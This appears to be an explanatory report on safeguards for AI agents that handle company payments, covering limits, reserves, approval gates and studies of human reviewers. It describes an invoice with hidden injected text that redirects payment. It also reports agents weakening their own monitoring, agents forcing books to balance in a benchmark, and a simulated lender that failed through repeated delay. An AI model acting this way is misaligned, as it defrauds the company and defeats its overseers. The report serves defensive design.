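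Software checks take very little time. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a small prototype with a limit of $10 per payment and $100 a day. Across the test scenarios, the limits cut spending from $550 to $400, while average response time rose from 442 to 477 milliseconds. The paper gives other average response times elsewhere, all under half a second. The prototype was not connected to a bank.

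### A cash reserve the agent can't commit

A minimum reserve stops an agent from spending the money the company needs to survive a bad month. The payment software works out what the agent may use:

available cash = bank balance − payments in progress − other bills already due − reserve

If a company has $5 million in the bank, $600,000 of payments in progress, $900,000 of wages due on Friday and a $2 million reserve, the agent has $1.5 million available. Keeping the reserve in an account that the agent's login can't access is safer still, because an error in this calculation then can't let the agent spend it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) takes a similar position in its title.

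A reserve can't stop cash from falling for reasons the agent doesn't control, such as customers who pay late. GPT-5.4's lender ran out of money this way, because of its lending and repayments. For a company like that, the reserve mainly serves as a warning while there is still money in the bank.

There is little evidence that reserves help. The fixed rule that won CEO-Bench had a spending cut-off that worked much like a reserve, but it also did many other things, so the cut-off may not explain its win. Holding the $2 million in reserve also costs the company $80,000 a year if it could instead use the money to repay debt at 4 per cent interest.

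### Approval gates

Whether a payment needs a person's approval should depend on how much of the money the company could recover after a mistake, as well as on the amount. A $40,000 transfer between the company's own accounts is easy to reverse, while $4,000 sent to a stranger's account abroad may be gone within hours. If the company would lose on average 1 per cent of the first and 80 per cent of the second, the expected losses from a mistake are $400 and $3,200, so the smaller payment needs stricter controls.

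Approval gates take staff time. Suppose a company pays 100 invoices a day and a proper check takes five minutes. If six invoices need approval, the checks take half an hour. If 50 do, they take more than four hours, and the approver will be tempted to skim.

An approval should cover one exact payment. In *Trident* (2026), a security design for agents, the approver sees every detail of the proposed action and whether each detail came from a trusted source. The approval then permits that action once. If the agent later changes the account number, it needs a new approval, which would not be required if the approver had accepted only "pay the carrier's invoice."

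The approver also needs to know why the agent deferred a case. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, on 300 invented banking cases. When the rules were only in the model's instructions, 27 per cent of the cases it deferred came without a usable explanation. With fixed checks outside the model, this fell to 7 per cent, and the share of correct decisions rose from 42 to 91 per cent.

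The explanations improved because fixed checks took over about a third of the cases and filled in complete explanations from templates, not because the model learned to explain itself better. Even if all those decisions changed from wrong to right, they would account for only 33 of the 49 percentage points gained, so something else in the system must have helped. A fixed rule also determined the correct answers, which may have favoured the fixed checks. A company can still apply the templates' requirements by rejecting any referral that doesn't state what is missing, why it matters and what would settle the case.

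### When a supplier's bank details change

*A2AS* (2025), a security framework for agents, describes an invoice with hidden text that makes an agent replace the supplier's account number with a thief's. The framework suggests that a person confirm sensitive details such as bank accounts. *Trident* is stricter, and blocks a payment to an account number taken from an email without offering it for approval, so that a hurried approver can't let it through.

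Suppliers do change banks, so the company needs a safe way to accept new bank details. An employee should call the supplier on a number that was on file before the invoice arrived, because the number on the invoice may belong to a thief. A different employee then updates the supplier's record. This check fails if a thief has already changed the phone number on file, but a waiting period after any change to contact details makes that kind of fraud harder. The check may delay payment by a day or two, but only for the few invoices with new bank details. There seem to be no published trials of it with finance agents.

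Ordinary payments should take the account number directly from the supplier's record. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that stores payment details in fixed fields that software retrieves, so the model never has to retype them. This would guard against an invented account number like the one Anthropic's shopkeeping agent gave its customers.

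### One policy and three requests

A company might let its agent pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 per invoice and $300,000 a day, using the suppliers' bank accounts on file. Larger payments would need an employee's approval, and those above $50,000 would need approval from two employees. People would handle every change of bank details. The agent couldn't borrow or draw on the company's $2 million reserve.

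One morning, the agent receives a $4,200 invoice for packaging and an $8,400 invoice from a regular carrier that lists a new account number. It also proposes drawing $2 million from the company's credit line, because its forecast shows cash falling to $1.4 million in March.

| Step | Packaging invoice | Carrier's invoice with new bank details | Credit line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Agent matches the invoice with the order and the warehouse's delivery record | Agent does the same and reports the new account number | Agent sends the forecast and its assumptions to the treasurer |
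| Apply the rules | Payment software checks the supplier, account, amount, daily total and reserve | Payment software blocks the payment because the account doesn't match | Bank gives the agent's login no power to borrow |
| Confirm the facts | No further check | Employee calls the supplier on the old number, and a colleague updates the record | Treasurer compares the forecast with the bank balance and the latest closed books |
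| Decide | Payment software, under limits people set | Authorised approver | CFO and a second authorised signatory |
| Carry out | Payment software | Payment software | Treasurer instructs the bank |
| Check afterwards | Employee compares payments with the bank's record the next day | Same check, and the supplier confirms receipt | Controller checks that the books show both the cash and the debt |

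Nobody reviews the packaging invoice before the company pays it, which is reasonable because the amount is small and people outside the payment process supplied the order and delivery record. The software should also reject any invoice whose number matches one the company has already paid.

The carrier's invoice is below the agent's limit, but people still decide whether to pay it because the bank account is new. If hidden text had fooled the agent into presenting the new account as the old one, the software would still have found the mismatch. If the carrier says on the phone that it hasn't changed banks, the company has lost nothing and knows that someone is targeting it.

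A request for approval to draw on the credit line should have a deadline. An unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal, and refusing to borrow could be a worse mistake than borrowing. The bank may also stop the company from drawing on the line once the company's finances deteriorate. If the treasurer doesn't respond within two working days, for example, the request should go to the CFO.

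### Safeguards against slow failure

GPT-5.4 would never have reached a payment limit at the simulated lender, because it mostly did nothing. A slow failure can also be a series of payments that each look harmless. For example, paying a duplicate $900 invoice every week costs $46,800 a year.

A company can guard against neglect by giving the agent compulsory tasks and reducing its authority when it misses one. For example, if March's books are not closed by the tenth working day of April, the monthly forecast is missing, or cash falls more than 5 per cent short of the forecast for two months in a row, software outside the agent switches it from making payments within limits to preparing them for approval. The restriction stays in place until a person has dealt with the cause.

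Requiring an agent to close the books could lead it to force them to balance, as some agents did in AccountingBench. The software should therefore accept a close with an unexplained difference and send the difference to an accountant.

Funding decisions need an earlier trigger, based on how long the cash will last:

months of cash left = (cash − reserve) ÷ monthly fall in cash

If funding takes up to six months and investors may refuse the first request, the company needs 12 months of cash to make two attempts, plus perhaps another month's worth because its books are a month old. When it has less than 13 months of cash, people, not the agent, make the decision. The firm in the earlier example, with 12 months of cash, would already be below that limit.

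At GPT-5.4's lender, cash fell from $37.4 million to $34.4 million in month 27. At that rate it would last 11.5 months, so the trigger would have gone off seven months before cash dropped to $1.9 million. But the average monthly fall over three months was about $2 million. At that rate cash would last more than 17 months, and the trigger would not have gone off. A cautious company would use the shorter estimate. It would get some false alarms, for instance after an annual tax payment, and each might take up an hour of the treasurer's time.

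The evidence for these safeguards is only indirect. The monthly routine that helped Gemini 3.5 Flash in EnterpriseArena was only written advice, and no person was available to take over. Closing the books more often was only loosely related to survival among the models in the March tests.

### Logs, a stop control and a return to manual work

A log can help people find wrong payments, although it can't prevent the first one. For each payment, a complete log records which documents the agent opened, what it proposed, which version of the rules the software applied, who approved the payment, and the bank's confirmation. The agent must not be able to edit the log or turn off alerts, because OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring. Uddin and colleagues' prototype records a reason with every refusal, and Baracaldo recommends standard error codes. If 30 refusals in a month have the code for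 a mismatched bank account, someone is probably attacking the company.

A stop control has to work at the bank as well as on the agent. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes hard limits that halt an agent between actions, so they cannot stop an action already under way. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overspent on resources such as model usage, describes a similar gap. If a request's cost is available only after the request has run, a gateway can block only the next one.

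If a treasurer stops an agent at 10:05, a payment it sent at 10:04 may still go through. The stop control should block the agent's login at the bank and cancel any payments still waiting. Because an instant transfer leaves no time to cancel, it also helps to hold the agent's payments for a single release each afternoon, though this delays them by up to a day. Any member of the finance team should be able to stop the agent, but restarting it should take two people.

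When the agent is unavailable, employees still have to pay wages. They need their own bank access, a current list of what is due, and supplier records they can use without the agent. The company can test these arrangements by having the team make all payments by hand for one day each quarter. This slows work on those days, but it may reveal, for example, that nobody still at the company knows how to upload the payroll file.

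### Signed payment mandates

An outside business can't tell from a company's own limits whether an agent has permission to pay, but it can check a signed mandate. This is a digital document that states what the agent may do, with a cryptographic signature that exposes any later change. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification that Google contributed to the standards process, allows two forms of mandate. If the user is present, they see the final purchase and sign for that payment. Otherwise, they sign a set of limits in advance, and the agent later signs a specific payment with its own key.

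Whoever provides the card or account details must check the payment against the signed limits before releasing those details. AP2 requires this check to run in fixed code, and the screen where the user signs can't rely on a language model. The limit is therefore enforced outside the agent, as it is in a company's own payment system.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows limits on the recipients, the size of each payment, the total budget, the number and frequency of payments, and the dates. A finance team could allow one payment a month to a software vendor for a year, up to $2,000 each and $20,000 in total. The $20,000 limit would stop the agent from paying the maximum every month.

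The specification defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. If one system wrote a $200 limit as 20,000, meaning cents, and another read the number as dollars, the agent could spend $20,000.

Signed receipts can later show what each party saw. But Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) warns that such records don't help a user whose agent made an unapproved purchase. A mandate also can't show that a purchase within its limits was sensible.

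Mandates aren't yet very useful for paying ordinary supplier invoices, because they are designed for purchases from online merchants, and AP2 lists real-time bank transfers as future work. Common standards are also at an early stage. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for authentication standards, announced work based on AP2 and a Mastercard design. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has a draft framework out for comment.

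In September, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International announced a joint effort to identify and verify agents, according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* (2026). Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, wrote that month that the industry still had no reliable way to confirm who or what was behind an agent's transaction (World Economic Forum, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*, 2026).

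### Safeguards for each delegation level

Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises companies to match review, approval and segregation of duties to the risk of each use and to how much the AI's output influences decisions. The table applies this to the five delegation levels. Each level also needs the safeguards in the rows above it, except that payments covered by limits don't need prior approval.

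| Delegation level | Safeguards to add | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Own login with read-only access, a log, and forecasts checked against outcomes | None for payments |
| Prepare | Drafts kept apart from the real books, and bank details taken from supplier records | Time for a person to check and post the work |
| Act after approval | Approval of each exact payment, independent checks of new bank details, a stop control and manual drills | Hours, or a day or two for new bank details |
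| Act within limits | Limits on payments, totals and recipients, a cash reserve, and automatic loss of authority after missed tasks | Under a second for the software checks |
| Act freely | A separate account holding only money the company can afford to lose | None |

The last row works for small experiments, such as the online businesses that Andon Labs gave $1,000 each. It doesn't work for borrowing, because a loan can commit the company to far more than the balance of any account the agent controls. Funding decisions should therefore be set no higher than "act after approval", and in the example above the agent only prepares them.

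## Whether human reviewers catch an agent's errors

An approval gate protects a company only if the approver notices the agent's errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. In experiments, though, reviewers miss a large share of errors, especially when errors are rare.

One reason reviewers miss an agent's errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. It can lead an approver to pay an invoice that the agent has matched with the wrong order, or to overlook a duplicate invoice because the agent didn't flag it.

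### How many errors trained people find

Reviewers miss errors even when no AI has misled them. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) describes a 1999 experiment in which people searched a spreadsheet for errors. Individuals found 63 per cent of them and teams of three found 83 per cent. In two similar experiments that *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) cites, individuals found 51 and 66 per cent.

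If three people each missed 37 per cent of errors independently, together they would catch 95 per cent (1 − 0.37³). The teams caught fewer, which suggests that people tend to miss the same errors, so a second approver probably adds less protection than a company would expect.

Wrong advice from a machine can mislead even very experienced people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside them. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones.

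The effect looks much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 per cent. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must be higher. The experts had also made their own estimate before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less likely to follow wrong advice.

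*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some reassurance, because it found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did their usual work. Nine of the studies it collected found the bias and four did not, but several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. A treasurer has more at stake than those workers, but the radiologists did too, so having a stake in the result may not be enough to prevent the bias.

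Finance professionals sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals to choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. About two-thirds saw an AI's recommendations. Even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, this group chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. They were also just as likely to follow an AI that discriminated by gender and nationality as one that didn't.

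The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes research in which experienced auditors discounted good advice from specialists when it relied heavily on AI. The researchers attribute this partly to auditors' discomfort at seeing digital skills valued above traditional accounting expertise. An auditor who dismisses an agent's correct warning about a supplier can cost the company as much money as one who accepts a wrong match.

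There is little direct evidence on how well accountants review an LLM's work. In a survey reported in Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26 per cent of executives said AI errors had reached their board or people outside the company. This confirms that some errors get past review, but the survey doesn't measure what share. The best measurements of people supervising agents come from programming.

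### Approving an agent's work step by step

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect, much as a false entry can make the books match the bank balance. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults (39 per cent). In 79 per cent of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

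Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds in finance, the best approver is someone who knows the suppliers and accounts well, regardless of their skill with AI tools.

Participants' alertness also faded quickly. They fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, but the effect could matter for payment approval, where a reviewer may see a hundred correct payments between two errors.

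Anthropic tested the approval step with 1,053 paid testers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Partway through each tester's session with a coding agent, Anthropic replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue.

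The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But real users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of such requests. Most are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval. People may therefore be more willing to challenge a few substantial proposals than many small ones, although some may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

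Many experienced users stop approving an agent's actions one by one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

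Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. The figures don't show how many errors these people catch. The strategy also suits code better than payments, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but a treasurer who steps in after a bank transfer may be unable to reverse it.

### A thousand payments a day

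Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 payments a day, 1 per cent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 70 per cent of the wrong ones. Each day, reviewers would stop seven of the ten wrong payments and miss three, so the company would make 750 wrong payments over 250 working days.

A 70 per cent detection rate is plausible for errors this rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the searches contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of searches did.

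If each check takes five minutes, 1,000 checks take 83 hours, which is too much work for ten people to finish in an ordinary working day. A company will be tempted to hurry the reviewers or check fewer payments. The table uses invented detection rates to compare the results.

| Review policy | Wrong payments among those reviewed | Caught | Paid in error each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, by reviewers who catch 70% | 10 | 7 | 3 |
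| All 1,000, by tired reviewers who catch 35% | 10 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Riskiest 100, by reviewers who catch 70% | 6 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Riskiest 100, by fresh reviewers who catch 90% | 6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Random 100, by reviewers who catch 70% | 1 | 0.7 | 9.3 |

One person could review the riskiest tenth of payments in about a day, and fewer wrong payments would get through than if tired staff checked everything. This result depends on how well the company can identify doubtful payments, and the table assumes that the riskiest tenth contains six of the ten errors. It would have to contain nearly eight for fresh reviewers to do as well as careful review of every payment. If the riskiest tenth also includes every large payment, the errors that get through will at least be small.

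Two agents with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

### Why a series of delays is hard to catch

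A reviewer can check a payment against an invoice but has no similar document for checking a decision to wait. For the earlier firm with 12 months of cash, the last safe month to ask for funding was month six. Each month of delay after that adds about 17 percentage points to the risk that the money will come too late.

Each month, the agent recommends waiting one more month, and the firm still has cash. A reviewer who judges each recommendation separately could approve three in a row, by which point the firm has a 50% chance of running out of cash before more money arrives. GPT-5.4's simulated lender failed after a much longer series of such months.

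Repeated reviews may not help much. If a reviewer had an independent 20 per cent chance of challenging the agent each month, the chance of at least one challenge in six months would be 74 per cent (1 − 0.8⁶). But a reviewer who accepted the agent's reasoning in January will probably accept the same reasoning in February, so the real chance could be much closer to 20 per cent.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who reviewed a web-browsing agent's work and accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. For the same reason, a treasurer who saw that an agent had made regular forecasts and market checks might accept its mistaken decision to wait.

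Reviewing several of the agent's decisions at once would probably help. A single page could show the last six forecasts beside the actual balances, the last safe date to ask for funding, and how many months in a row the agent has recommended waiting. The reviewer could then be required to write down why waiting is better than asking now. There seem to be no published tests of such a page with treasurers.

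### What improves review

An approver who makes their own estimate before seeing the agent's answer can compare the two. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less uncritically on an AI's recommendation if they make their own decision before seeing it. A treasurer could write down the lowest cash balance they expect next quarter, then open the agent's forecast and investigate any difference of more than 10 per cent. This takes time, so it suits a few large decisions better than hundreds of invoices. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can become a formality or make people more attached to a mistaken first view.

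In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researcher encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations.

How a screen presents the evidence also affects whether reviewers catch errors, but a clearer display can give them false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three summaries of an agent's work with 12 people. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a cited explanation, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which could explain part of the gap.

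They then built a fuller interface around the checklist and tested it with 12 other people. Accuracy was 77 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary display, but the test was too small for that difference to mean much. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of seven with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. Green ticks beside an invoice could similarly reassure an approver without making them more accurate.

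It is safer to show reviewers the evidence itself, such as the account number on the invoice next to the one on file. Rejecting a payment should also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

Software can also direct reviewers' attention to likely errors. MIT Sloan Management Review's *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice* describes a field experiment at the consultancy Accenture with a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in an LLM's text. Accuracy improved, and the work did not take significantly longer. A payment screen could similarly highlight an amount twice the supplier's usual bill.

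Some organisations plant errors to keep reviewers alert, but the evidence that this works is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports seven attempts to improve the detection of rare targets, including having people work in pairs and slowing them down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image.

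Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring what share of errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 70 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of 46 to 88 per cent. The payment software must block any payment that contains a planted error, even if someone approves it.

Random sampling can reveal errors that the company's risk ranking misses. In the illustration, four of the ten wrong payments are among the 900 that nobody reviews. If someone checked a random 50 of those 900 each day and caught 70 per cent of the errors in the sample, they would find about three errors in a 20-day month. This would stop very few bad payments, but it would show the company that its ranking was missing some.

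### A second model as the reviewer

Software doesn't get tired, so a second model may be a better reviewer than a person who has already approved 50 requests. In Anthropic's test, a model-based check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and its success rate did not fall in longer sessions. If a similar check caught 89 per cent of the wrong payments in the illustration, about one a day would get through instead of three.

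The test also suggests that adding a tired human reviewer after such a check helps little. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that the model let through. Together, the model and the testers would have stopped 89.6 per cent, barely more than the model alone.

Anthropic sells the product it tested, and the results concern code. Willison (2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*) agrees that the check is better than constantly asking people for approval. However, he notes that 11 per cent of the commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation.

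A more basic weakness is that two models may make the same mistake. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test were planted, so the 89 per cent doesn't show how often the check would catch an agent's own errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge, even when set to high effort.

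A second check helps much less when both checkers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose two models each miss 11 per cent of wrong payments. If their misses were independent, 1.2 per cent would get past both (0.11²). If the second model missed 60 per cent of the payments that the first had missed, 6.6 per cent would get past both, more than five times as many.

A company can measure this by giving the checking model a mix of correct payments and the agent's past errors, identified from the accountants' corrections. If the model caught 89 per cent of planted errors but only 40 per cent of the real ones, six wrong payments a day would get through, twice as many as with the human reviewers in the illustration. The test must include correct payments because a model that blocked everything would catch every error but also stop the company from paying its suppliers.

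Using a model to check payments makes most sense for routine ones, because reviewing hundreds of them would exhaust a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A company asks for outside funding only a few times a year, so approval fatigue is less of a problem, and the treasurer has time to make an estimate before reading the agent's.
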